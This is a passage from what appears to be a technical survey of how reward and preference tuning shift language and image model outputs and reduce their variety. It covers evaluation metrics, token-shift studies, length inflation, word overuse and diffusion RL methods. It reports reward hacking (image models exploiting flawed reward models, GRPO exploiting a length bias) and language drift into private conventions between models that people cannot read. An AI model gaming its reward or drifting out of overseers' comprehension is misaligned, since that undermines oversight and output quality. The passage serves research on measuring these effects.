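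Neither measure depends on which seed produced which image, so both stay near zero if tuning only changes which seed produces which image. Either a change in style or a loss of variety can raise them, so a high value doesn't show which occurred.

A severe change in a few images can also have little effect on FID. Suppose tuning shifts the features of 1% of the images by a distance $d$ in the same direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean moves by $0.01d$, which adds only $0.0001d^2$ to the first term of FID. Shifting every image's features by $d$ in that direction would add 10,000 times as much.

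### Damage that an average can hide

In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for such concentrated damage after two kinds of adaptation. Customization teaches an image model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few pictures. Concept removal tries to stop a model from generating something, such as nudity. They did not study reward tuning, so their results show what the measures can miss but not how much damage reward tuning does.

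The base model and each adapted model generated images for the same 10,000 prompts, using the same seeds. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits features into roughly interpretable concepts, then estimated how strongly each concept was present in each image. For every concept, the difference in average strength between the base model's images and the adapted model's was converted to a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means no change, a score near 0 means a large fall, and a score near 1 means a large rise.

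As a control, they compared two sets of images that the unmodified model generated from different seeds. The scores clustered tightly around 0.5, while most of the adapted models also had concepts that scored near 0 and 1. The control was demanding because changing the seed adds chance differences that same-seed comparisons largely avoid. But the scores compare averages, so they would miss a concept that disappeared from one prompt's images and appeared in another's.

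To check whether the models could still depict ordinary things, Laria and colleagues had each one generate 240 images of every class in a standard recognition test. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of each class's images to get a prototype, then matched each real test photo to the nearest prototype. If a model no longer generates recognizable frogs, its frog prototype moves and photos of real frogs are matched to other classes.

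After one concept-removal method, SPM, the FID between base and adapted images was 3.6 and the KID was 0.00002, yet the worst of the ten CIFAR-10 classes lost 18.9 percentage points of accuracy. With another method, EraseDiff, the FID was 322 and the worst class lost 91.9 points, but the model was nearly unusable. SPM's 18.9-point loss may partly reflect chance, because it is the worst of ten results and the researchers report no seed-only control for this test. A class can also lose accuracy because a neighbouring prototype has moved. Even so, a low FID doesn't guarantee that every subject has been preserved.

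DriftScope searches for the affected subjects. A user supplies two image models and a prompt with a gap, such as "A photo of a ...". A language model proposes words for the gap, and DriftScope adjusts the proposals to maximize the difference between the image models' cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image draws on each word. The tool compares the models on the same seeds, repeats the search from many starting points and ranks the words by how much the maps differ.

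For the model that SPM had modified to remove nudity, the most affected words were "body", "woman", "baby", "goddess" and "sheet". Same-seed images for affected words had an average LPIPS distance of 0.33, against 0.14 for words that the tool ranked as stable. The gap was much smaller for Stable Diffusion 3.5 after customization, at 0.54 against 0.53. The search takes a lot of computation, and its rankings mean little if adaptation has damaged the whole model.

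### Variety within a set

The most common measure of variety is the average distance between all pairs of outputs:

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(y_i,y_j).$$

Here $K$ is the number of outputs and $d$ can be any distance between two outputs, such as DreamSim for images or sentence-embedding distance for text. The outputs in each set should normally come from the same prompt. Otherwise, a model that draws the same dog for every dog prompt and the same cat for every cat prompt would have an average distance above zero, even though its outputs don't vary within a prompt. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports average LPIPS distance both within each prompt and across all images.

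Harrington and colleagues note that one very different image can raise the pairwise average on its own. The Vendi score is less vulnerable to this. It is calculated from the matrix of similarities between all pairs of the $K$ outputs, divided by $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting matrix show how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$, an effective number of different outputs. It is 1 if all outputs are identical and $K$ if no two have anything in common. The next table compares three sets of four images, using cosine distance.

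| Set of four images | Average pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two unrelated pairs of identical images | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| All different, with every pair at distance 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.93 |

The pairwise average gives the first and last sets the same value and ranks the two pairs of duplicates above both. The Vendi score ranks the last set highest. But it can never exceed the number of outputs, so a comparison is only fair if both models generate the same number. It also misses any differences that the underlying embedding doesn't capture.

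For text, distinct n-grams measure variety in wording. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens, and the basic measure divides the number of different n-grams by the total. "Please fix the boiler before Friday" contains five two-word sequences, all different. Two copies contain ten, of which five are different, so the score is 0.5. Longer texts repeat more sequences by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues divide instead by the number of different n-grams they would expect from random draws. Both versions count paraphrases as variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that preference tuning and other later training could leave Olmo 3's wording as varied as before, or more so, while the meanings became more alike.

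Lee and colleagues use average edit distance to measure the diversity of generated DNA sequences. Edit distance suits DNA better than English answers, which can be paraphrased in very different words without changing their meaning, although different DNA sequences can also have the same biological effect.

### How a measure can be fooled

Harrington and colleagues optimized the starting noise of image models to make the four images for a prompt as different as possible. When they used DreamSim, a neural-network distance, as the target, some images became blurry. Blurring one image increased its distance from the others without adding meaningful variety. Sensitivity to blur is an advantage of neural-network distances over pixel distance, but here it made the score easy to raise.

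Other targets failed differently. Optimizing the distance between colour histograms, which count how often each colour appears, encouraged plain backgrounds in different colours. Optimizing LPIPS made existing content more varied but didn't restore missing content. If the prompt asked for a surfboard and the first images lacked one, the optimized images lacked one too.

The gain was partly specific to the metric being optimized. Optimizing DreamSim in SDXL-Turbo raised the average DreamSim distance from 0.25 to 0.76, but DINO distance rose only from 0.59 to 0.72. An image-quality score based on human preferences fell from 0.263 to 0.243.

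These failures occurred because the distance was being optimized directly, which is not usually the case in reward tuning. But reward tuning can produce blur for other reasons, as it did in the experiments with legible text described earlier, and a perceptual distance may then count that blur as variety. A measure can also share a weakness with the reward. The image rewards HPSv2 and PickScore are both built on CLIP, so CLIP distance is a poor check on a model tuned on either.

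### A workable protocol

A fair comparison uses the same prompts and seeds for the reference and tuned models. Some prompts should be unrelated to the reward, because side effects may appear there. The evaluator should also run the reference model with a second set of seeds, as a seed-only control. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) observes that changing only the seed can greatly alter an image's composition, quality and faithfulness to the prompt.

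Each of the three kinds of movement needs its own measure and control:

| Quantity | Images | Text | Seed-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the distribution | KID between the two models' images | KL divergence, if the probabilities are available | For KID, two reference sets with different seeds |
| Change in a single output | DreamSim, same prompt and seed | Entailment score and edit distance, same prompt | Two reference outputs with different seeds |
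| Loss of variety | Vendi score within each prompt | Vendi score within each prompt | Reference score recomputed with new seeds |

For KID, the Vendi score and paired text distances, the controls show how large a difference could be due to chance. For this to work in the KID comparison, the tuned set should also use the second set of seeds, since shared seeds would make the two models look more alike. For same-seed images from a deterministic model, the control provides a scale. A distance of half the control means tuning changed the picture half as much as a new seed would, by that measure.

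The evaluator should report the worst prompts or subjects alongside each average. The worst of 500 noisy results will look bad even if nothing has changed, so it is better to find the worst prompts with half the seeds and measure them again with the other half. If a prompt about hospital signs still shows a large change on the new seeds, the change probably isn't a fluke.

The last step is to check the measures against human judgement. Harrington and colleagues showed people two grids of four images and asked which had more variety, collecting ten answers for each of 80 prompts. People tended to pick grids optimized for the Vendi score over grids optimized for average pairwise DINO distance. An evaluator could show people two before-and-after pairs, ask which pair differs more, and count how often DreamSim distances rank the pairs the same way. Asking people what changed would also help,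 since a distance of 0.3 could come from a new camera angle or a missing surfboard.

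## How far do the wording and meaning of text shift under preference tuning?

A single different token can change the rest of an answer, so researchers compare the tuned and pretrained language models on the same text. They give the pretrained model the beginning of an answer written by the tuned model and check how highly it ranks the token that comes next in that answer. Repeating this at every position shows where the two models' predictions differ.

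### Where the tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 1,000 prompts in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned on example answers and then with human preferences, wrote each answer by always choosing its most probable next token. The pretrained Llama 2 ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Facts mostly appeared where the models agreed, and the models disagreed most near the start of an answer.

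Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant. But a few shifted tokens can add up to a large shift in the whole answer's probability. A token outside the pretrained model's top three has a probability of at most 1/4 under that model. If a 200-token answer contains 16 such tokens, the pretrained model would write it less than once in four billion attempts, while the chat model, always taking its top token, writes it every time. The log-ratio for the whole answer is at least 22 nats. Because the comparison uses ranks, a position also counts as unchanged if tuning raises its top token's probability from 40% to 95%.

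The Llama 2 Chat result also doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the model first went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Lin and colleagues also tested two chat models that had only supervised fine-tuning, and found a similarly low share of shifted tokens and many of the same shifted words. A model can therefore learn much of the assistant style without a reward stage.

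Later work examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. This is reward optimization but not preference tuning, because nobody judges which output is better. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR models built directly on it. At each position in the RLVR models' answers to competition mathematics problems, it measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the pretrained and tuned models' next-token distributions. This is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their mean, and it can't exceed log 2.

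The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, which was trained without a KL penalty and with a looser limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability. But of two smaller DAPO models trained on the same data, the one with the tighter limit had fewer changed positions and larger changes at the most affected ones.

As with Llama 2 Chat, the shifts were largest on average near the start of an answer. They rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Even where the models differed substantially, the tuned model's top-ranked token was usually among the pretrained model's top three.

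The team then swapped tokens to test how much these positions matter. As the pretrained model wrote an answer, they took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two models diverged strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4%, raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 8% to over 25%, roughly the SimpleRL model's own level. Swapping about 29 tokens from the pretrained model into the SimpleRL model's answers lowered its accuracy to 8%. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader. The share of tokens that tuning changes is therefore a poor guide to how much the outcome changes.

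### Length, formatting and overused words

Preference tuning often makes answers longer. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company developed its in-house language model, reports that Qwen3-8B's answers grew longer after DPO on two tests. On Ru-Arena-Hard, a Russian-language test of difficult requests, the average answer grew 49%, from 1,388 tokens after supervised fine-tuning to 2,064 after DPO. On the company's own test, it grew 25%, from 308 to 384 tokens.

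The Ru-Arena-Hard score also rose, from 74.9 to 85.1, so some of the added length might have been useful. But the developers then used GRPO with a length penalty and a KL penalty, and the resulting model scored 86.0 with an average of 1,220 tokens. The DPO model they compared it with scored 85.6 with 2,010 tokens, so most of the extra length was unnecessary for the score.

Researchers disagree about why DPO lengthens answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, say DPO exploits a human bias towards longer answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the lengthening to the training objective. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers can have more influence on training. Both causes may contribute, but DPO's objective can't be the only reason tuning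 lengthens answers, since GRPO without the two penalties also exploited its reward model's bias towards long answers in the company's experiments.

Changes in formatting are harder to tie to the preference stage. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes and formatting such as headings and bullet points in essays by twelve chat models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by human writers ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. When Freeburg asked for plain prose, almost all the headings and bullet points disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words.

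Freeburg attributes the differences in em dash use between developers' models to preference tuning, although the models' pretraining data and supervised examples also differ. In the study's only comparison with a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before tuning and none afterwards. The difference amounts to only a handful of dashes across ten short essays, and the tuned version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

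In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts and asked for continuations. The tuned version used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the pretrained version. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, but 0.6 represents only one or two uses in the whole sample, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one did, and it used 813 of those more often than the abstracts' human authors did.

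The tuned Llama had received both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and either could have caused the overuse, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer the overused words. They showed participants 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length, in which one version contained more of these words. Participants chose that version in 52.4% of 4,039 judgements. Preference tuning could therefore have caused the overuse, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

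Optimization can turn such a slight preference into a large shift. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.1. At the optimum for a KL penalty with $\beta$ = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the model producing the version with more overused words rather than the other by about 2.6. With $\beta$ = 0.02, it multiplies those odds by about 120.

Sampling settings can also affect style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' writing with human texts and found that a pretrained Llama 3.1 came closest overall. When continuing a text, GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0, where a model always takes its most probable token. A fair comparison of style before and after tuning therefore needs the same temperature for both models.

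In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent use of "goblin" to a particular reward. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train this personality tended to score outputs mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task.

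OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures such as goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Model outputs containing these words also ended up among the supervised examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but that model still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. These figures are relative, so they don't show how often the models mentioned goblins.

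### Language drift

Human raters are unlikely to reward text they can't read. Earlier experiments rewarded models only for completing a task, and the models' language deteriorated, a problem called language drift. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) fed the output of a French-to-English translation model into an English-to-German one. They used reinforcement learning to reward the first model according to the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence.

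The German improved from 16.3 to 24.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, but the English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. To describe a child sitting on a rock, the first model wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second turned this into the correct German sentence. One trained model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference translation had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

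Most of the improvement didn't require any drift. When Lee and colleagues trained only the second model, the German score reached 22.4 and the English stayed the same. Training both models with an added reward for fluent English raised the English score to 21.6, but some content still went missing, such as the colour of a man's black jacket. A further reward for English that matched a picture of the scene raised the English score to 23.7 and the German to 27.9. The models trained with these added rewards drifted less and did the task better.

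Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of drift, in grammar, meaning and use. In their game, a speaker model describes one of two pictures and a listener model guesses which one. Both models earn a reward if the guess is correct.

| Drift in | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "it is camping camping" | Probability under a general language model |
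| Meaning | "tree" used for the ground | Probability under a captioning model that sees the picture |
| Use | "Mike has a hat", true of both pictures, but the listener picks the right one | Gap between the trained listener's accuracy and people's |

Before reward tuning, the listener model picked the right picture from the speaker's captions 77% of the time, and people did so 78% of the time. Reward tuning without a KL penalty raised the listener model's accuracy to 82% but reduced people's to 62%. Adding a KL penalty made the captions far more grammatical, but people's accuracy was still only 69%.

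Lazaridou and colleagues isolated drift in how messages are used by making the speaker model choose from captions that people had written for the target picture. This kept the messages fluent and accurate. But as training updated more parts of the speaker and listener models, the listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 96% while people's fell from 92% to 88%. The two models had developed private conventions that weren't visible in the words alone.

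Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, reduced drift by repeatedly copying a model, tuning the copy for the task, and training the original to imitate the copy's outputs. RLVR could allow similar drift, because a reward for the final answer does not directly constrain the reasoning before it. Token comparisons would probably flag a surprising word such as "punk", but would be less likely to reveal that an ordinary sentence had acquired a private meaning.

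### Supervised fine-tuning or the reward?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned the pretrained Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate a larger model's solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. Compared with the pretrained model, the rank of the chosen tokens shifted by an average of 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after supervised fine-tuning. On an instruction-following test, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised fine-tuning.

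When asked for a resignation email, the model trained with reinforcement learning shifted 14 tokens. A supervised version trained on long reasoning shifted 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". Longer outputs leave more room for shifts, so the raw counts overstate the difference. But *Sparse but Critical* also found that supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did, and that these changes occurred throughout the answer.

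Supervised fine-tuning may have moved the model further in these results because its examples came from another model, whereas reinforcement learning trained the model on its own outputs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that imitating Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3-14B, and attributed this to the closer match between the two Qwen models. Supervised fine-tuning might shift a model much less if the examples resemble what it would have written itself.

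Comparing a model immediately before and after the reward stage gives a clearer answer, as with the lengths for Qwen3-8B. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does this for reasoning in a model already trained on worked puzzles. Reinforcement learning added no new kinds of reasoning step but changed how the model combined the existing ones. On hard olympiad problems, the model's longest unbroken run of calculating and checking steps grew from 3.2 to 6.6 on average. On the training puzzles, it both proposed hypotheses and backtracked less often.

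Even this comparison can miss effects that began with an earlier reward. Karouzos and colleagues, who used Olmo 3's checkpoints to trace losses of variety, list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of Olmo 3's supervised examples. OpenAI had already tuned those models with rewards. A habit that a reward created in one model can therefore pass to another through imitation, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. Someone who compared the second model only before and after its own reward stage would attribute that habit to supervised fine-tuning.

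## How far do images shift under reward tuning, and how much variety remains?

In language models, the effects of the reward are often hard to separate from those of supervised fine-tuning. This is often easier with image models, because researchers can apply the reward directly to a published model and compare the result with the original.

Three methods from 2023 shaped reward tuning for images. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action and uses reinforcement learning to make the steps that lead to high-scoring images more likely. DPOK adds a KL penalty to a similar method. DRaFT instead backpropagates the reward through the generation steps. The DRaFT paper reported that tuned models sometimes lost variety and produced visual patterns specific to the reward, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026).

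### How each reward changes the pictures

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images token by token, for about 3,000 steps per reward. One reward was HPS, a learned prediction of human preference. Another came from an object detector, and a third from a multimodal language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The team also tried HPS and the detector together.

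Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for including the requested objects and matching the prompt. The pictures had over-saturated colours, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model made the pictures match their prompts better by those measures, but they became simple scenes with an object in the centre, and their aesthetic and preference scores fell.

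Every reward also produced structural damage, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, one damaged and one undamaged for the same prompt, and checked how often each reward model scored the undamaged image higher, counting ties as half correct.

| Reward model | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
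|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

HPS did no better than chance, within the margin of error. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, so training on it would do little to discourage damage. Aesthetic Score rated the damaged picture higher more often than chance would explain, so optimizing it might encourage damage.

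The researchers then built a reward specifically for detecting damage by optimizing the question they asked an existing vision-language model. This reward was right 80% of the time. Adding it to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro model's realism rating from 0.47 to 0.66 on WISE, a test in which GPT-4o rates the pictures. The model's aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours were less exaggerated.

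However, the same test shows that tuning on an imperfect reward can also help. Tuning the smaller Janus-Pro model on HPS alone raised its rating for consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30 and its realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45. For the larger model, consistency fell from 0.43 to 0.42 and realism from 0.55 to 0.47. An imperfect reward may therefore still improve a weak model even when it makes a stronger one worse.

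### Distance from the original model

These ratings show how the pictures changed, but not how far they moved from the original model's. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that distance for two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. They trained the older version, SD1.5, on prompts for 45 common animals, and the newer SD3.5 Medium on more complex scenes. The table gives their results for models tuned on PickScore, another learned predictor of human preference. DRIFT is their proposed method. Nabla-GFlowNet uses the reward's gradient, but is trained to match the original distribution reweighted by reward rather than to maximize reward.

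| Model and tuning | Reward | FID from original | Recall | Vendi score | DreamSim variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, untuned | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 94 | 0.75 |
| DDPO | 0.64 | 24.2 | 0.22 | 48 | 0.43 |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 23.7 | 0.22 | 44 | 0.41 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.67 | 18.1 | 0.34 | 55 | 0.47 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.89 | 19.0 | 0.34 | 56 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.94 | 22.1 | 0.34 | 56 | 0.63 |
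| SD3.5 Medium, untuned | 0.29 | 0 | 1.00 | 81 | 0.65 |
| GRPO | 0.80 | 47.3 | 0.08 | 37 | 0.36 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.81 | 42.4 | 0.12 | 40 | 0.39 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.79 | 31.5 | 0.15 | 50 | 0.45 |
| DRIFT | 0.94 | 36.3 | 0.18 | 50 | 0.46 |

The reward is PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. FID compares the tuned model's images with those of the untuned model. Recall is the share of the untuned model's images that are similar to at least one tuned image, meaning no farther from it than its tenth-nearest neighbour is. The last column measures variety within a model's output as the average squared DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt.

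Ordinary GRPO removed about 45% of the variety within prompts on both models. Its recall of 0.08 on SD3.5 means that 92% of the original model's pictures no longer had a close counterpart among the tuned model's. FID was twice as high on SD3.5 as on SD1.5 despite the similar loss of variety, but the two models were tested on different prompts, so their FIDs are only roughly comparable.

The untuned rows have perfect scores because they compare a set of images with itself, and the researchers report no control that changes only the seed. They do include CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's representation during generation and requires no training. On SD1.5, CADS raised DreamSim variety to 0.78, but its recall was only 0.65 and FID was 8.3. A recall well below 1 therefore doesn't always mean variety has fallen.

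The Vendi scores also need care because they partly reflect differences between prompts, say between a cat and a horse, which tuning is less likely to remove. The untuned SD1.5 scored 79 in the main evaluation, which used 40 images per prompt. A score can't exceed the number of images, so Liu and colleagues must have calculated it over several prompts together.

### More variety without a smaller shift

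DRIFT preserves variety in three ways. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group of similar ones, which leaves out extreme scores that would pull the model sharply in one direction. It adds noise to the prompt's representation during training. It also gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group, and caps that bonus because noisy or poor images could otherwise earn very large ones.

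On SD1.5, DRIFT kept much more variety among images from the same prompt than GRPO with a KL penalty, but its images were further from the original model's, with an FID of 22.1 against 18.1. Averaged over all the tuning methods in the comparison, DRIFT's FID was 3.7% worse on SD1.5 and 5.3% better on SD3.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that gains in reward and variety don't always bring a model's outputs closer to the original distribution.

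DRIFT's extra variety covered no more of the original model's outputs on SD1.5, where recall was 0.34 for both DRIFT and GRPO with a KL penalty. This makes sense because DRIFT's bonus rewards images for differing from each other, not for resembling those outputs. Part of the gain in variety may also be specific to the measure, since the bonus itself uses DreamSim distance. DRIFT's advantage over GRPO with a KL penalty was 33% on DreamSim but only 3% on the Vendi score.

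The paper also argues that variety would fall even if the reward were perfect. The KL-penalized runs used $\beta$ = 0.001. If beagle and spaniel pictures started out equally likely and beagles scored 0.005 higher, the optimal model under that penalty would generate beagles about 150 times as often. Real training moves toward this point but stops well before it. People may slightly prefer beagles on average without wanting a model that hardly ever draws another breed.

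### How to read a reward–diversity frontier

Researchers often compare methods with a reward–diversity frontier. They save copies of a model during training and plot each copy's reward on the horizontal axis and its variety on the vertical axis. The untuned model is at the upper left, and the points usually move right and down as training continues. By these two measures, one method is better than another if it keeps more variety at the same reward.

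Comparing methods only by their final results can be misleading. Suppose two methods both start at a reward of 0.3 and a variety of 0.75, and each loses 0.05 of variety for every 0.1 of reward gained. If the first stops at a reward of 0.5 and the second at 0.9, they end with varieties of 0.65 and 0.45. The first seems to preserve variety better, but only because it stopped at a lower reward.

On SD1.5, GRPO with a KL penalty ended with slightly more DreamSim variety than Nabla-GFlowNet (0.47 against 0.46) but a lower reward (0.67 against 0.89). Nabla-GFlowNet might well have had more variety if it had been stopped at a reward of 0.67. The FID comparison between DRIFT and GRPO with a KL penalty is also made at unequal reward, because DRIFT had gained much more. The table can't show which method would have shifted the model less at equal reward, which is the comparison needed to test the minimal-change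 hypothesis.

Two methods don't have to be compared at equal reward to tell which is better when one has both higher reward and more variety. DRIFT beat the other tuning methods on both reward and DreamSim variety, and on SD3.5 adding a KL penalty to GRPO slightly improved reward, FID and variety. The size of an advantage still depends on where the runs stopped. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 36% in DreamSim variety for DRIFT on SD1.5, comparing DRIFT at a reward of 0.92 with other methods at 0.55 to 0.65. This probably understates DRIFT's advantage at equal reward, because variety usually falls as reward rises.

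The horizontal axis can also be misleading because it usually shows the proxy reward, and two models with the same proxy reward may differ greatly in quality. Plotting a second frontier with human ratings or a reward not used in training on this axis is a useful check.

### A method that kept almost all the variety

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, found almost no loss of variety with their method, LeNO, which leaves the image model unchanged and trains a separate network to adjust the starting noise. Training tries 32 random variations of each adjustment and reinforces those whose images score above the group's average. The trained network makes one adjustment per image, so users don't have to search for good noise.

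The researchers tested LeNO on SDXL-Turbo, a model that can generate a picture in one step, with 100 new prompts and eight seeds per prompt. The table shows how much of the original variety remained after 800 training steps.

| Reward | LPIPS variety kept | DINO variety kept |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 101.2% | 99.5% |
| Aesthetic score | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| ImageReward | 104.9% | 105.5% |

The lowest value at any point up to then was 97.7%. Two automatic measures of image quality also improved under every reward.

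Kim and colleagues also limit how far LeNO can shift the distribution. They prove that the KL divergence between the adjusted noise and ordinary noise is at most a constant times the average squared size of the adjustment. SDXL-Turbo computes each image deterministically from the noise, so by the data processing inequality the same limit applies to the images.

Kim and colleagues report neither FID nor the distance between images generated from the same seed before and after the adjustment, so their results don't show how much the images themselves changed.

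### The optimizer, the reward or the length of training?

The reward alone can't explain why LeNO kept its variety while GRPO lost nearly half, because both results include models trained on PickScore. In the DRIFT experiments, replacing PickScore with HPSv2, a version of HPS, made little difference to the variety left after GRPO. DreamSim variety ended at 0.41 with PickScore and 0.43 with HPSv2 on SD1.5, and at 0.36 and 0.35 on SD3.5. But both rewards build on CLIP and predict human preference, so a different kind of reward, such as a detector that favours simple, centred scenes, might affect variety differently.

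Differences in the amount of optimization probably explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues found that the range of images shrank steadily as GRPO training continued. LeNO's variety figures come from step 800 of a standard 5,000-step run. Its PickScore rose by 0.47 on the prompts used for the variety test and by 0.78 in the main test, while a GRPO run on SD3.5 in another study, described below, raised PickScore by 1.6. The models and prompts differ, but LeNO seems to have stopped much nearer the left end of the frontier, where less variety would normally be lost.

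The optimizer probably matters as well. In the DRIFT experiments on SD1.5 with PickScore, the tuned models kept between 55% (GRPO) and 83% (DRIFT) of the original model's variety, as measured by DreamSim. LeNO can only produce images the original model could already generate, and its adjustment depends on the starting noise, so different seeds can improve in different ways. When Kim and colleagues used the same adjustment for every seed, the reward soon stopped rising. But LeNO doesn't always preserve variety. When they applied it to a model that designs protein structures, the share of usable designs rose from 15% to 31%, while the average similarity between structures rose from 0.34 to 0.38.

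Some researchers have suggested that methods with access to the reward's gradient are more likely to exploit its errors. The results for Nabla-GFlowNet, one such method, are mixed. It reached a higher reward than GRPO both with PickScore on SD1.5 and with HPSv2 on SD3.5. It kept more variety than GRPO on SD1.5 but slightly less on SD3.5, where its FID was also higher (60 versus 55).

The training prompts are another possible cause. LeNO was trained on 55,000 prompts and the SD1.5 models on 45 animals, and a narrow set may make it easier for a model to converge on one successful composition. Separating these causes would require tuning the weights and the noise of the same image model separately, with the same prompts and reward function, and comparing the results at equal reward scores.

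### KL penalties

The KL penalty in the DRIFT experiments restored only 17% of the DreamSim variety that GRPO had lost on SD1.5, and only 11% on SD3.5. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty acts only on images the tuned model still generates. Once the model has almost stopped drawing spaniels, few samples remain that could push it back towards them. They tested only one penalty strength, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more variety but reduced the reward.

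Kim and colleagues tested LeNO with four penalty strengths, including zero. ImageReward rose by 0.19 without a penalty, 0.25 with $\beta$ = 0.01, 0.14 with $\beta$ = 0.1 and 0.01 with $\beta$ = 1. The strongest penalty prevented nearly all the improvement. The weakest penalty's apparent 0.06 advantage over no penalty is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.1 in each figure. They didn't report how varied the images were at each setting, so these results don't show whether the penalty preserved variety.

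### Clipping

Developers can also limit how far each update moves the model, rather than its total distance from the baseline. To do this, GRPO divides the probability of each generation step under the updated model by its probability under the model that produced the image. If this ratio rises above a set limit for a high-scoring image, clipping stops the update from raising it further.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that clipping was failing in image models. The log of the ratio averages below zero, by an amount that varies between steps. In their Flow-GRPO runs, the ratios for high-scoring images never reached the upper limit, so clipping never restrained the updates that favoured those images. GRPO-Guard corrects the average, puts the ratios for all steps on a common scale and evens out the size of the updates.

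The researchers compared the two methods without a KL penalty, when their proxy rewards were almost equal. They measured quality by averaging scores from three other reward models, scaled so that the untuned SD3.5 Medium scored 1.

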